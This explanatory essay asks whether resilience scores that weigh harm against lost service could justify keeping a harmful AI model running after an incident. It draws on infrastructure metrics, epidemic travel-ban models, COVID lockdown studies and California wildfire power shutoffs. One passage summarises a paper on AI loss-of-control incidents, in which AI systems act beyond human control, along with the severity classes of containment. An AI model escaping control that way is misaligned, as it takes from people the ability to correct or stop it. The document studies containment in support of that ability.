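# Whether resilience scores that count both harm and lost service can justify keeping an AI model running after an incident

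## The decision after an incident, and how engineers score resilience

A company that runs a large AI model may learn, months after release, that the model is hurting people or that someone could use it to hurt them. The company can switch the model off, but by then other firms have built products on it and people have arranged their work around it, so switching it off also hurts people, often different ones. Engineers who study power grids and water supplies have a standard measure of lost service, called a resilience score, and a group of epidemic modellers has extended it to include the harm a disease causes. Their version sometimes scores containing the disease lower than doing little. Could the same calculation ever justify leaving a dangerous AI model running?

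An *incident* is an event or a finding after release showing that a deployed model has caused harm or could cause it. If a researcher demonstrates a way around a model's safeguards, that counts as an incident even if nobody has used it yet. A *full shutdown* ends all access to the model for all users, whether for hours or permanently. A *partial measure* is any lesser response, such as a filter, a blocked feature, restricted access or a return to an earlier version. *Dependent services* are the work, products and public services that stop or get worse when the model is unavailable. A *substitute* is another model, tool or manual method that can do at least some of the same work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, points out that habits built around one model may not carry over to a replacement that is equivalent on paper.

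Companies sometimes shut a model down completely after an incident. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, taken down over toxic output, and Meta's Galactica, taken down over made-up answers. Both had been public for only days, so little depended on them. The framework warns that a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break applications that other companies have built. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 was larger. Anthropic disabled the model in June 2026 because of a US export-control directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though Fortune (2026) reported that the company's less powerful models stayed available.

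### From a curve to a number

A resilience score is based on a curve that plots how much of its normal job a system is doing over time. The curve is flat until the shock, drops, sometimes stays at the bottom for a while, and then climbs back. Bruneau and colleagues introduced it in 2003, in work on earthquakes. In their version, function dropped instantly and recovery began at once, following a roughly straight line, so the lost function formed a triangle. They measured lost resilience by the triangle's area. A deep, short failure and a shallow, long one can have the same area, which is both the measure's appeal and its weakness.

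Later authors also allowed for curves in which failures spread before repair starts or recovery is never quite complete. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications that draw such curves and found that researchers most often adopted measures based on the area. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) reports that most system-level measures of resilience for energy networks are still derived from the curve.

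Ganin, Massaro and colleagues (2016), in *Operational resilience*, gave the area the form that matters for the AI question. They start from *critical functionality*, K(t), the share of normal function that a system delivers at a given moment, from 0 to 1. For a network this can be a weighted share of the working parts, where each part's contribution depends on its importance and on how far it still works. They add up K over a fixed period, the *control time* T, and divide by what an undisturbed system would have delivered over the same period. If the undisturbed system sits at 1 throughout, the division leaves a plain average:

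r = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ K(t) dt

That average is the *resilience score*. It runs from 0, for a system that delivers no service during the period, to 1, for a system that delivers full service throughout.

For simulations in the same paper, Ganin and colleagues built a network of 1,000 nodes in four layers. The lower layers need supplies from the upper ones, and a node that loses its supplier may be able to switch to another. With one top-layer node disabled, functionality never fell below 0.97 and the score was 0.983. With five nodes disabled in every layer, functionality fell as low as 0.8 and the score was 0.893. In a harsher case, ten top-layer nodes failed and the chance of switching was only one in four. Functionality fell to 0.4, but the score was still 0.728. Scores below 0.5 are mostly for catastrophes that last, and a system can score above 0.9 despite a very bad week.

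Ganin and colleagues deliberately leave the probability of the shock out of their method. They take some damage as given and assess how well the system copes. This makes sense for a grid operator who can't forecast which storm will come, but it suits many AI incidents less well. Those incidents are findings about what a model *could* do, and people disagree mostly about how likely the harm is. Anyone who wants to score such an incident has to get that likelihood from another source.

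### A worked example, and three choices behind it

Over 100 days, one hypothetical service falls to 40% of normal function for 10 days and then recovers evenly over 20 more. It loses the equivalent of 6 days of full function while at 40% (0.6 × 10) and another 6 during recovery (half of 0.6 × 20), for a total of 12, so r = 0.88. Over the same period, a second service stops entirely for 5 days and then returns to full function. It loses 5 days, so r = 0.95. The second service scores higher despite stopping completely because it loses less function in total.

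The ranking depends on the control time, however.

| Control time | Falls to 40%, slow recovery | Stops for 5 days, then returns |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 30 days | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 100 days | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 365 days | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Over one week, the degraded service scores higher because the period ends before its slow recovery lowers its score. Over a year, the two services score nearly the same. Poulin and Kane note that for any system that recovers, the score approaches 1 as the control time grows. An analyst can therefore make an outage look trivial by choosing a long enough control time.

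Poulin and Kane found several ways of fixing the period in the literature. Some analysts use the average recovery time, which cuts off the slower recoveries. Others use the longest recovery time, which has no value if a system never fully recovers, so it can't be used when an AI model is permanently withdrawn. Others use the system's whole working life or a period that matters to the people affected, such as the number of days a region's fresh water reserves would last. With a permanent withdrawal, the score also doesn't drift towards 1 as the period gets longer. If substitutes immediately replace 70% of the old function and the rest never returns, the score is 0.7 whether the period is a month or a decade.

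The analyst also has to decide what counts as function. Poulin and Kane sort the options into availability (whether the equipment is working), productivity (how much of the demand it meets) and quality (how good the service is). For an AI model, these might be the share of time that it responds, the share of requests that it completes, and how accurate or useful its answers are. The three measures can give very different results. Eisenberg, Alderson and Seager (2019), in *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?*, drew several curves for the near-collapse of the Oroville dam in 2017. The scores changed depending on whether they plotted the dam's storage or its release of water, and on the timescale they used.

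The score also depends on the baseline, the normal level against which the analyst measures the loss. A fixed baseline is simplest, but a baseline can also follow seasonal demand. If the five-day stop falls over a holiday when demand is half its usual level, measuring against seasonal demand raises the score from 0.95 to about 0.97, since fewer people were there to miss the service. A baseline can also move in response to the shock itself, which can make the score misleading. Poulin and Kane report that three years after Hurricane Katrina, some regions had half as many electricity customers as before the storm. A utility that counts only the customers who remain can show a full recovery. So could an AI company whose users had given up and left, and whether its recovery curve is honest depends on whether those users found something as good or went without.

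The score counts every unit of lost function equally, an assumption its users seldom defend. Five days at zero function lower the score as much as fifty days at 90%. This may be close enough for a service that drafts marketing copy. But if a hospital uses the service to check prescriptions, fifty slightly slow days are an annoyance, while five days without it may be dangerous. Other summaries of the same curve treat the two cases differently. Ganin and colleagues also define robustness, the lowest point that functionality reaches. By that measure, the service that keeps running impaired (0.4) scores higher than the one that stops completely (0), whenever the control time covers both low points.

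Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that the curve is the wrong model of resilience. They argue that researchers rarely draw it for real crises, that nobody has validated it in practice, and that at Oroville it left out the improvised actions that saved the dam. Their claim about improvisation rests on that one case, but the criticism that the score depends on the analyst's choices has much broader support. Poulin and Kane, who are friendlier to the method, cite several studies in which different measures led to different recommendations.

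Software can make part of the scoring less dependent on the analyst. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, object that results vary with the analyst when the start and end of a decline and recovery are marked by hand. They trained classifiers on simulated wireless network outages to find those boundaries. The best classifiers' average error in the resulting resilience measures was between 0.35% and 0.82% on wireless networks, and between 1.65% and 9.56% on a simulated airport not used in training. The classifiers locate the dip well, but they can't determine whether the plotted measure, such as the share of delivered packets or the length of the runway queue, was the right one.

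A reasonable rule when comparing responses to an incident is to fix the function, the baseline and the control time before looking at the results, and to use the same ones for every option. This makes the score harder to skew towards a preferred option, though it can still mislead about how bad an outage was.

### A perfect score for a harmful system

Both services in the example lose points only for lost function. A third service might answer every request for all 100 days while some of its answers hurt people. Its K and r would both stay at 1. If the operator stopped it for five days to repair the flaw, the score would drop to 0.95.

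On the basic resilience score, stopping the model counts only as a loss, unless the flaw would eventually have brought the service down by itself. The score leaves out harm, so the number of people the model hurts doesn't affect whether stopping or continuing ranks higher. If a company cited this score as its reason for keeping a harmful model online, that reason would not account for the harm.

An obvious fix is to plot quality instead of availability. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes something similar for banking. In Shelby's example, a firm uses a model to score credit applications and moves into a new group of customers. The model keeps answering on time and the uptime monitors show no fault, but its judgements fit the new customers less and less well. Shelby calls the service "continuously available and continuously wrong". British financial regulators already require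 firms to set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption that each important service can bear. Shelby would extend it to cover correctness, with a threshold set in advance at which a degraded model counts as failed.

A measure of answer quality captures harm to the person who receives a bad answer, but not harm to anyone else. If a model helps an intruder break into a company's network, the measure would go up because the answers were useful to the intruder. A resilience score therefore needs a separate term for harm to third parties.

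It lacks one partly because risk analysts work with threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, while resilience analysts work with robustness and recovery. *Risk‐Resilience Feedback to Assure Critical Societal Functions* observes that neither scientists nor practitioners have systematically used the ways systems fail and recover to inform risk management. Deciding whether to stop a harmful but useful system requires both kinds of analysis together.

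A resilience score can take account of harm in at least two ways, which tend toward opposite conclusions. One is to include harm in K, the system's functionality. This gives a *combined score*, which counts both the direct harm and the disruption caused by containment. Massaro, Ganin and colleagues (2018) built one for disease and travel restrictions in *Resilience management during large-scale epidemic outbreaks*. The other is to make safety a condition. In *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026) count a system as functional only when it meets every requirement set by its human stakeholders, including safety limits. They then ask how much damage of various kinds the system could take before it fails a requirement. They test this on a production line with about 110 machines and 40 types of part, measuring resilience as the share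 of possible combinations of damage under which the line still meets all its requirements.

The two designs would lead to very different decisions about an AI model. In a combined score, enough useful service can outweigh some amount of harm, so a dangerous model may score higher than a full shutdown. If safety is a condition, a model that breaches its safety limit has a functionality of zero however many people it serves. Until someone fixes the flaw, it scores the same whether it is on or off. Choosing between these designs therefore settles much of the argument before the analyst enters any data. That choice is a moral judgment about whether service to some people can make up for injury to others, and plotting resilience curves can't settle it.

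### Does anyone score AI shutdowns this way?

As of December 2026, no paper, AI laboratory or regulator appears to have applied a score combining harm and lost service to the shutdown of an AI model, though a company could be doing so privately.

Some of that work uses "resilience" in a different sense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, includes a resilience metric, the percentage of multi-step tasks in which the agent recovers from its own early errors. An agent could score 100% while carrying out a fraud. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, is closer to the engineering tradition. It follows an AI system that learns as it operates, from steady state through disruption to recovery, and tracks whether the system can still make decisions without human help. The resulting curve resembles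 the one engineers use, but it measures the system's performance and leaves out effects on people outside the system.

The closest match to the actual decision is an older document with no formula, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of checks for developers. It tells developers to work out in advance when they would have to shut down a live AI application, completely or in part. They should write down how a shutdown would affect the people involved, work processes and the organisation, including the extra time and cost, and compare this with the damage that could follow if the application stayed on. A combined score would include the same two things. The catalogue gives no common unit for them and no rule for close cases, so two careful developers could fill in the same form and reach opposite decisions. It is doubtful that a score would improve on this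 if the developers would disagree about the weights anyway, but it would at least show where they disagreed.

Unlike the catalogue, Shelby's framework describes how much losing the model would hurt a firm. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on a manual or simpler method, and irreducible if losing the model means losing the service. Shelby offers only these categories and leaves a numerical measure of substitutability to future work. The framework is also about a bank protecting its own services from the loss of a supplier, and it does not account for harm that the supplier's model might be doing to other people in the meantime.

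Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, weighs the damage done by containment, though for far more extreme events, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The paper sorts responses into severity classes. The mildest involve closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The most severe response to a hostile AI is to shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent an existential catastrophe. The response depends on a judgement about which class an event belongs to, not on an average of harm and lost service or an exchange rate between them.

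Gruetzemacher also treats the harm from a shutdown as something people can reduce in advance. Sturdier food supplies, medicine supply chains and power systems would make an emergency shutdown less destructive, and officials who know the damage will be manageable are more likely to order one when they need to. Preparation can also reduce the harm from stopping an ordinary AI model with paying customers. A combined score computed on the day of an incident takes the customers' dependence as given, so heavier dependence strengthens the case for leaving the model on. Some of that dependence will exist because the developer and its customers never prepared a fallback.

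## How the epidemic score combines illness and restrictions

In January 2018, Massaro and colleagues published a score that combines the illness and disruption that occur under a containment policy into one number. A travel ban that keeps a disease out of a city, for example, also delays medical supplies and specialist staff. Epidemic modellers at the time mostly judged such policies by how many infections they prevented.

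### Towns, travellers and a product

The simulation has 25 million people spread across 5,000 subpopulations, which work much like towns. Each town has travel links to about six others on average, though a few hubs have many more. Within each town, the disease follows the standard SEIR model, named after its four states: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. People who catch the disease spend about a day and a half exposed, when they can't yet pass it on, and then about three days infectious. Everyone infected then recovers with lasting immunity, and nobody dies. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows inside a town only if R₀ is above 1.

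Infected people don't travel in this model, so exposed people carry the disease between towns. A government can slow the spread by cutting travel to a fraction p of the normal level, and the simulations range from p = 1 (no restriction) to p = 0.00001. The cut applies to every town at once and lasts until nobody anywhere is infected. Real governments can lift restrictions early or target particular places, and much of the result depends on the simulated government being unable to do so.

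The score has two ingredients. H(t) is the share of towns free of disease at time t. A(t) is the number of people travelling at time t, divided by the number who would travel in normal times. A travel restriction lowers A, but A also dips without one, because infected people stay at home. Functionality is the product of the two:

K(t) = H(t) × A(t)

The score r is the average of K over the control time, just as for a power grid.

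Massaro and colleagues multiply the two factors because the product responds more to small changes and stays between 0 and 1 without further adjustment. These are reasons of convenience, and multiplying also makes the score less sensitive to one factor when the other is low. During a near-total travel ban, for example, with travel at 1% of normal, K is about 0.01 if nearly every town is healthy and 0.003 if only 30% are.

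The score also depends on the control time, which Massaro and colleagues set, for each value of R₀, to the longest time that the epidemic took to die out at any level of restriction. Disruption therefore lasts for the whole period in the slowest epidemic, while the average for a fast one includes a long stretch of normal life after it ends.

### The invasion threshold

R₀ counts the people whom one person infects. The corresponding number for towns, R\*, is the average number of towns that one infected town infects. If R\* is above 1, the disease can spread across the network, and if it is below 1, the outbreak fizzles out after a few towns. Cutting travel lowers R\*. The invasion threshold is the level of travel, p_c, at which R\* equals exactly 1:

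p_c = (1/N̂) × ⟨k⟩² / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) × (μ + λ)R₀² / (2(R₀ − 1)²)

Here N̂ is the average population of a town, k is a town's number of travel links, and angle brackets mean an average over all towns. λ is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and μ is the rate at which infectious people recover. Large towns and busy hubs lower the threshold p_c because they give the disease more chances to spread between towns, so the government has to cut travel more to stop it. A higher R₀ also lowers the threshold. Under the formula, a disease with an R₀ of 3.5 has a threshold about a tenth as high as one with an R₀ of 1.3.

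Just above the threshold, the disease still spreads through the network, but very slowly. The number of infected towns doubles in a time proportional to 1/(R\* − 1), so lowering R\* from 2 to 1.1 makes the doubling time ten times longer, and lowering it to 1.01 makes it a hundred times longer. Travel restrictions stay in force until the last case is gone, so they last longest when a government cuts travel almost enough to stop the spread.

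### Why the middle scores worst

Massaro and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of p and R₀. As travel fell, the disease reached fewer towns, and almost none below the threshold. On that measure alone, less travel is always better, but the score did not follow this pattern.

With light restrictions, nearly every town had an outbreak, but the epidemic ended quickly and life returned to normal, so r was high. As restrictions tightened towards the threshold, fewer people fell ill but the disruption lasted much longer, and r fell to its lowest value at the threshold. With even tighter restrictions, the outbreak died out close to where it had begun, the restrictions ended with it, and r rose back to nearly 1.

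The same pattern can arise without government orders. In a second set of simulations, the group left travel unrestricted and let people become afraid by meeting either infected people or others who were already afraid. Frightened people avoided travel and cut their contacts, which reduced their risk of infection to 15% of the usual level. As fear spread more easily, the score again fell to a minimum and then recovered. Massaro and colleagues attribute part of the dip to people relaxing too soon once cases declined, which led to a new wave and prolonged the outbreak.

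The group then repeated the travel experiment for the continental United States, using GLEAM, an epidemic simulator built on real population, flight and commuting data. The simulation started with five infected people in New York. The same three regimes appeared, with the lowest score at p = 0.00012. A government would have to stop all but about one trip in 8,000 to reach that lowest score, and restrict travel even further before the score rose again. Massaro and colleagues judged this virtually impossible. They concluded that in realistic settings, any feasible tightening of travel restrictions appears to lower resilience.

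That is a much stronger claim than "half-measures score badly", because it makes doing little the best option that a government can actually carry out. The simulation's transmission and recovery rates imply an R₀ of only about 1.07, so the simulated disease barely spreads. A more contagious disease would have an even lower threshold, which makes the near-total option look even less practical. However, the measure of lost travel may weaken the claim. The main text describes cutting only the flows that connect diseased areas, while the supplementary formula for A scales all travel by p. If the cuts really were local, that formula overstates the disruption whenever few areas are infected, which is the case near the threshold.

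### Three responses over 100 days

An example with one outbreak, a control time of 100 days and three possible responses shows where the ranking comes from. If the government lets the disease spread, 70% of towns are ill for 20 days and travel dips to 90% of normal, then everything recovers. With slow containment, 10% of towns are ill, but travel stays at half of normal for all 100 days. With a near-total stop, 1% of towns are ill and travel falls to 1% of normal for 10 days, after which the outbreak is over.

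| Response | H | A | Duration | r | r with H⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it spread | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20 days | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Slow containment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 days | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Near-total stop | 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 days | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the first row, K is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for 20 days and 1 for the other 80, so r = (20 × 0.27 + 80) / 100 ≈ 0.85.

Some readers will object that illness should count for more than lost travel. Massaro and colleagues allow for this with exponents, K = Hᵅ × Aᵝ, where a larger α gives illness more weight. The last column of the table uses α = 5. Slow containment then scores even worse, because 10% of towns are ill on all 100 days and each of those days now loses more. Letting the disease spread loses only another 0.05. H is back at 1 for the 80 days after the outbreak, so raising α can't lower the score on those days, and the total can never fall below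 0.80.

Lowering the weight on travel, β, changes the order only if β falls below about 0.07, which is close to ignoring travel. Replacing the product with a plain average of H and A gives scores of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.95, which leaves the order unchanged. So the ranking holds up well against the choices critics would challenge first.

The ranking of responses depends heavily on the control time, which is the period over which they are scored. Over any period shorter than about 27 days, slow containment scores better than letting the disease spread, because most of the recovery falls outside the period. Massaro and colleagues used the duration of the slowest epidemic, which favours fast outbreaks. There is a decent argument for this choice, since a shorter period would hide how long the slow option lasts.

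The other is that H recovers completely. Once the outbreak is over, a town where thousands of people died counts the same as a town the disease never reached. If H instead counted the towns that had so far escaped the disease, and the same tenth of towns stayed ill throughout slow containment, letting the disease spread would score 0.29, slow containment 0.45 and the near-total stop 0.89. The first two would swap places, but the near-total stop would still score highest.

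Treating every affected town as lost for good is too harsh, because most people recover. A fairer version would make only the deaths permanent. But if 1% of the people in affected towns die, and each death counts as a loss in proportion to the population, the score for letting the disease spread only falls from 0.854 to 0.848. Seven deaths per thousand people would be a catastrophe, yet they barely change the score. To rank that option below slow containment, an analyst would have to count each death roughly 70 times over. That weight may well be right, but it is a judgement about what a life is worth compared with a lost journey, and someone has to add it to the formula because averaging doesn't supply it.

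### What COVID-19 did to the argument

Massaro and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on weighting illness and travel equally, and that a more realistic version could include mortality, hospital capacity and the economic costs of both the outbreak and the restrictions. They also say the analysis should include ethical considerations, because a disease can do lasting damage or kill. They nevertheless end by warning that caution about new epidemics can lead to needlessly burdensome quarantines and travel bans. Their score gives this warning little support because it doesn't count deaths.

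Clausin, Rieckhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Multisystemic resilience to shocks*, compared 22 European countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, from January to August 2020. They kept three measures separate instead of combining them into a single score: deaths above the usual level, the strictness of restrictions, and economic output compared with its trend. Combining them would have meant deciding which mattered most, and they call that "fundamentally a political choice".

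They also found a real case of the flaw in the example above. Spain's weekly deaths peaked at 158% above normal, then dropped faster than in any other country whose recovery they could measure. Judged by speed of recovery alone, Spain had the most resilient health system, but it also had the highest total excess mortality. Deaths have further to fall after a high peak, so a measure that rewards fast recovery can give the worst outbreak a good score.

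Beesley, Patelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-dimensional resilience*, raise a similar objection. They describe Bloomberg's COVID resilience ranking as a seemingly arbitrary mixture of unlike things, and advise "extreme caution" with any single measure. In their own rough rankings of six countries, Sweden came first for economic stability and last for how its government's orders responded to the disease, while Israel came first for mobilising its health system and last for political stability. Beesley and colleagues still called New Zealand's response the best overall, because it came first in four of the six categories. When one option leads in almost every category, the weights hardly matter and a single score does little damage, but the overall rank of a country like Sweden or Israel depends on the weights chosen.

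The best defence of a single score is that a government has to choose. Whether or not it imposes a lockdown, its decision implies some weighting of deaths against restrictions, and a formula at least makes that weighting explicit. This defence works only if the analyst shows how the ranking changes under other weights. Massaro and colleagues suggest the exponents but report results only for equal weights.

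The pandemic also cast doubt on the trade-off itself. In the model, letting the disease spread reduces travel only slightly, because only the infected stay at home. But Clausin and colleagues found that, among the 22 countries, those with more excess deaths also tended to have larger economic losses, with a correlation of 0.69. They caution that the virus didn't hit every country equally, and a country hit early and hard could easily have had both many deaths and large losses whatever its policy. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with an A of 0.9 in the middle of a severe epidemic. A lower, more realistic A would reduce the score for letting the disease spread, though not by much if the epidemic is short.

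Sacco, Valle and De Domenico (2023), in *Proactive vs. reactive country responses to the COVID-19 pandemic shock*, built the kind of score that Massaro and colleagues had left for others, and in theirs deaths do affect the result. They combined five indices for each of 44 countries: closures, health policy, economic output, mobility and cumulative deaths per million people. Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, which had tried to eliminate the virus early, consistently did better than the rest. New Zealand's combined shock was about a thousandth of Italy's.

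That last figure makes the difference look larger than it is. Sacco and colleagues combined the indices by convolution, which produces a curve whose area equals the product of the original areas. A country that did four times better on each of the five indices would therefore appear about a thousand times better overall. The group also contained only three countries, and their advantage wasn't clear on the individual indices. Sacco and colleagues decline to call elimination the better strategy in principle, because it requires a capacity for government that not every country has, and because Japan and most of the Nordic countries did about as well without it. Their index does show that a combined score can count deaths permanently without penalizing stopping, since the countries in their data that stopped the virus early scored best.

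### Short and strict against long and moderate

The finding about half-measures has held up better than the advice to do little. In *Adherence and sustainability of interventions informing optimal control against the COVID-19 pandemic*, Di Domenico, Sabbatini and colleagues (2021) simulated the third wave in the Paris region in spring 2021. They plotted hospital admissions against a "distress index" rather than multiplying illness by restrictions. The index adds up lost mobility week by week, and its maximum of 10 represents a strict eight-week lockdown.

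The strength of each simulated lockdown came from French experience in 2020. The strict lockdown that spring cut trips by 69%. The moderate one in the autumn cut them by 43% at first, but by only 34% in its fourth week as people stopped complying. In the simulations, a strict lockdown of two weeks caused about as much distress as a moderate one of less than six weeks. Roughly 23,000 hospital admissions followed the strict lockdown over the next months, against an average of 47,000 for the milder options in the same range of distress. A curfew remained in place after each lockdown and vaccination continued, so the two strict weeks were not the only thing limiting admissions.

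The distress index is crude, since it counts lost mobility as suffering. In the survey data that Di Domenico and colleagues used, anxiety showed no significant link to how much people kept their distance. But the comparison doesn't depend on letting H recover or on choosing an exponent, because it measures illness and disruption separately. At similar levels of disruption, the short, strict option had far fewer people in hospital.

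Brunekreef, Teslya and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of adherence and stringency on the effectiveness of lockdown measures*, found that a weak lockdown can restrict people for months without making the outbreak smaller. In their model, a lockdown begins when infections pass a set level and ends when they fall below another. The longer it lasts, the more people tire of it and drop their own precautions. A lockdown that removed a quarter of physical contacts never brought infections low enough to end, so the population spent most of the 50 simulated weeks in it, and the final outbreak was about as large as with no lockdown, or larger. Strict lockdowns were short and effective if people complied, but they dragged on if the people least concerned about their health ignored the rules among themselves. The outbreak could then end up 20% larger than without a lockdown.

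The simulated population is small and closed, so the disease can die out for good, which makes strict measures look more effective than they otherwise would. Brunekreef and colleagues also didn't fit the model to a real epidemic. The model is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any of the numbers.

A partial measure can still work if it comes early enough. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that Britain should have locked down a week earlier than it did in March 2020, and cites modelling that puts the difference at about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. In her statement on the full *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's chair adds that the milder restrictions announced on 16 March might have shortened the lockdown, or conceivably made it unnecessary, had they come sooner. Moderate measures can also score well under the formula if they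 work quickly. If the restrictions in the slow containment example had ended the outbreak in 10 days instead of running for 100, the score would have been 0.945, higher than that of the near-total stop. In the travel model, moderate measures score badly because the disease's behaviour near the threshold always makes them slow.

### Was stopping really out of reach?

New Zealand got past the threshold for a time, which Massaro and colleagues thought no government could do. According to RNZ (2026), both reports of the country's Royal Commission on the pandemic found that its early elimination strategy saved lives, though the country had been poorly prepared.

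The threshold formula suggests how the 2018 prediction could be right about travel and still mislead. It has (R₀ − 1)² in the denominator, so as R₀ falls towards 1, the threshold rises steeply and much lighter travel cuts are enough. Below 1, the outbreak dies out inside each town, however much people travel. Stay-at-home orders, testing and isolation all reduce transmission within towns. The strict French lockdown reduced the number of people each case infected to 0.73, by Di Domenico and colleagues' estimate, while about a third of normal trips continued. The travel simulations tested only travel cuts, which are a weak measure for this purpose, so the finding that only near-impossible cuts could work doesn't extend to containment in general.

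New Zealand did well from an early lockdown, but its later experience fits the other half of the result. The Royal Commission found that the government kept Auckland in lockdown in 2021 for longer than officials had advised and didn't consistently weigh the wider harm to businesses, education and mental wellbeing, according to Chris Lynch Media's *Government response to Covid19 investigation*.

The score treats illness and restrictions in much the same way. If all travel stops for d days out of a control time of T, and everything then returns to normal, r falls by only d/T. In the 100-day example, a complete halt could last 55 days before it scored as low as slow containment. The combined score therefore penalises long half-measures and has no special penalty for stopping. This assumes that the stop ends the outbreak. If the disease comes back, the government has to stop travel again and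 the lost days add up. The same problem would arise if an AI model returned from a shutdown with its flaw intact.

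## Power lines, aircraft, medicines and reactors: when stopping was weighed against harm

Power companies in California regularly make the epidemic modellers' calculation in practice. In a strong, dry wind, a branch blown against a live line can start a wildfire, so the companies switch off the lines most at risk. This cuts power to homes, clinics and water pumps, and the companies have to show the state that the fire risk they avoided outweighed the harm they caused. American regulators of aircraft and medicines, and the Japanese authorities after the Fukushima accident, faced the same kind of choice but did much less of the calculation in public.

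### Switching off power lines in fire weather

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's regulator, requires power companies to do the calculation. In its reporting template, CPUC (2026) tells each company to explain, for every circuit, how it determined that the benefit of a shutoff outweighed the risks to the public. A circuit is a stretch of line that may serve a few hundred or a few thousand customers.

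Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event Report* (2025) covers the largest shutoff in the programme's history. Between 2 and 17 January 2025, the company cut power to 363,196 customers on 373 circuits, including 11,740 enrolled in a scheme for people with medical needs. The company did the counting itself, and its incident commanders used the results when deciding which lines to switch off.

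For each circuit, the company scores two events, a wildfire and a 24-hour blackout. Both scores give safety a weight of 50%, lost service 25% and money 25%. For the blackout, the company estimates deaths and serious injuries from earlier outages, such as the 2003 outage in the north-eastern United States, and raises the figure for circuits with many vulnerable customers or critical facilities. It counts lost service in customer-minutes without power and assumes a financial loss of $250 per customer. For the wildfire, a simulation estimates how many people, buildings and acres a fire would threaten over 24 hours. The company then divides the wildfire score by the blackout score, and a ratio above 1 favours switching off the circuit.

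The Acadian circuit serves 1,545 customers, so a day without power is 1,545 × 1,440 ≈ 2.2 million customer-minutes of lost service. Dividing by the scale's maximum of 2 billion and applying the 25% weight gives 0.000278. The financial loss is $386,250 on a scale that runs to $5 billion, which adds 0.000019, and safety adds the remaining 0.000029. The blackout scores 0.000327 in total. The simulated fire scores 0.0368, about 113 times as much.

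These are the figures for the first five circuits in alphabetical order. The company did not provide the last column, which is 1 divided by the ratio.

| Circuit | Customers | Buildings threatened | Ratio | Chance of fire at which the two sides balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acadian | 1,545 | 461 | 113 | 0.9% |
| Acres | 2,232 | 234 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Acrobat | 2,264 | 387 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Aidan | 974 | 978 | 378 | 0.3% |
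| Allview | 303 | 38 | 48 | 2.1% |

In every row, the ratio is close to 380 times the number of threatened buildings per customer. The method therefore treats one building in the path of a fire as equal to about 380 customers losing power for a day. The company's weights and scales set this rate, and anyone who disagrees with it can calculate how much it would have to change to alter a decision. For these five circuits, it would have to change by a factor of at least 40.

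The last column matters because the ratio compares a certain blackout with a fire that may not happen. The wildfire score accounts for the size of the fire but not the chance that the line would start one. A ratio of 40 therefore justifies a shutoff only if that chance is above one in 40. The real shutoffs also lasted longer than the assumed 24 hours. Allview's first disconnection was on 8 January and its final restoration was on 16 January. If the whole circuit was off throughout and the harm from the blackout grew in proportion to its length, Allview's ratio would fall from 48 to about 6.

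Crews inspecting the lines before restoring power found 72 instances of damage or hazards, about one for every five circuits. Not all would have started a fire, but if one in five had, the average chance of a fire per circuit would have been about 4%, which is above the balance point for all five circuits under the 24-hour assumption. Southern California Edison says it is "almost certain" that the shutoffs prevented multiple fires. The company is judging its own decision, but the damage gives the claim decent support.

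Southern California Edison bases shutoffs on thresholds for wind speed and for how easily a spark could become a major fire, rather than on the ratio. It starts switching off power as a circuit approaches these thresholds. Its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026) explains that the probability of equipment failure does not directly affect the thresholds, because a fire in high wind and dry fuel is "not an acceptable risk". The company treats safety as a condition, then uses a combined calculation to check and justify the result. Every scored circuit passes this check, often by a wide margin, so it can't have much influence on the decision.

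Pacific Gas and Electric, which serves northern and central California, does estimate the chance of ignition. In PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026), the company describes a model trained on about 650,000 past outages:

P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition | outage)

PG&E multiplies the result by the probability that a fire, once started, would become catastrophic, so it may cut the power even where failure is unlikely if the fire would be bad enough. It also calculates a ratio of benefit to risk, with a threshold of 1, but the meteorologist in charge may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below 1. PG&E says its eight-hour fire simulations can significantly understate the danger, which would be a reason to override the ratio to cut the power but not to keep it on.

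On 15 July 2026, PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers. All 24 distribution circuits in the plan had ratios above 1, and the company restored everyone's power within 24 hours of giving the all-clear. Inspectors found no damage. Southern California Edison argues that finding no damage doesn't prove a shutoff was needless, since debris can touch a line and then blow away. That is a reasonable argument about one event, but a company that found no damage year after year would have to conclude that its thresholds were too cautious.

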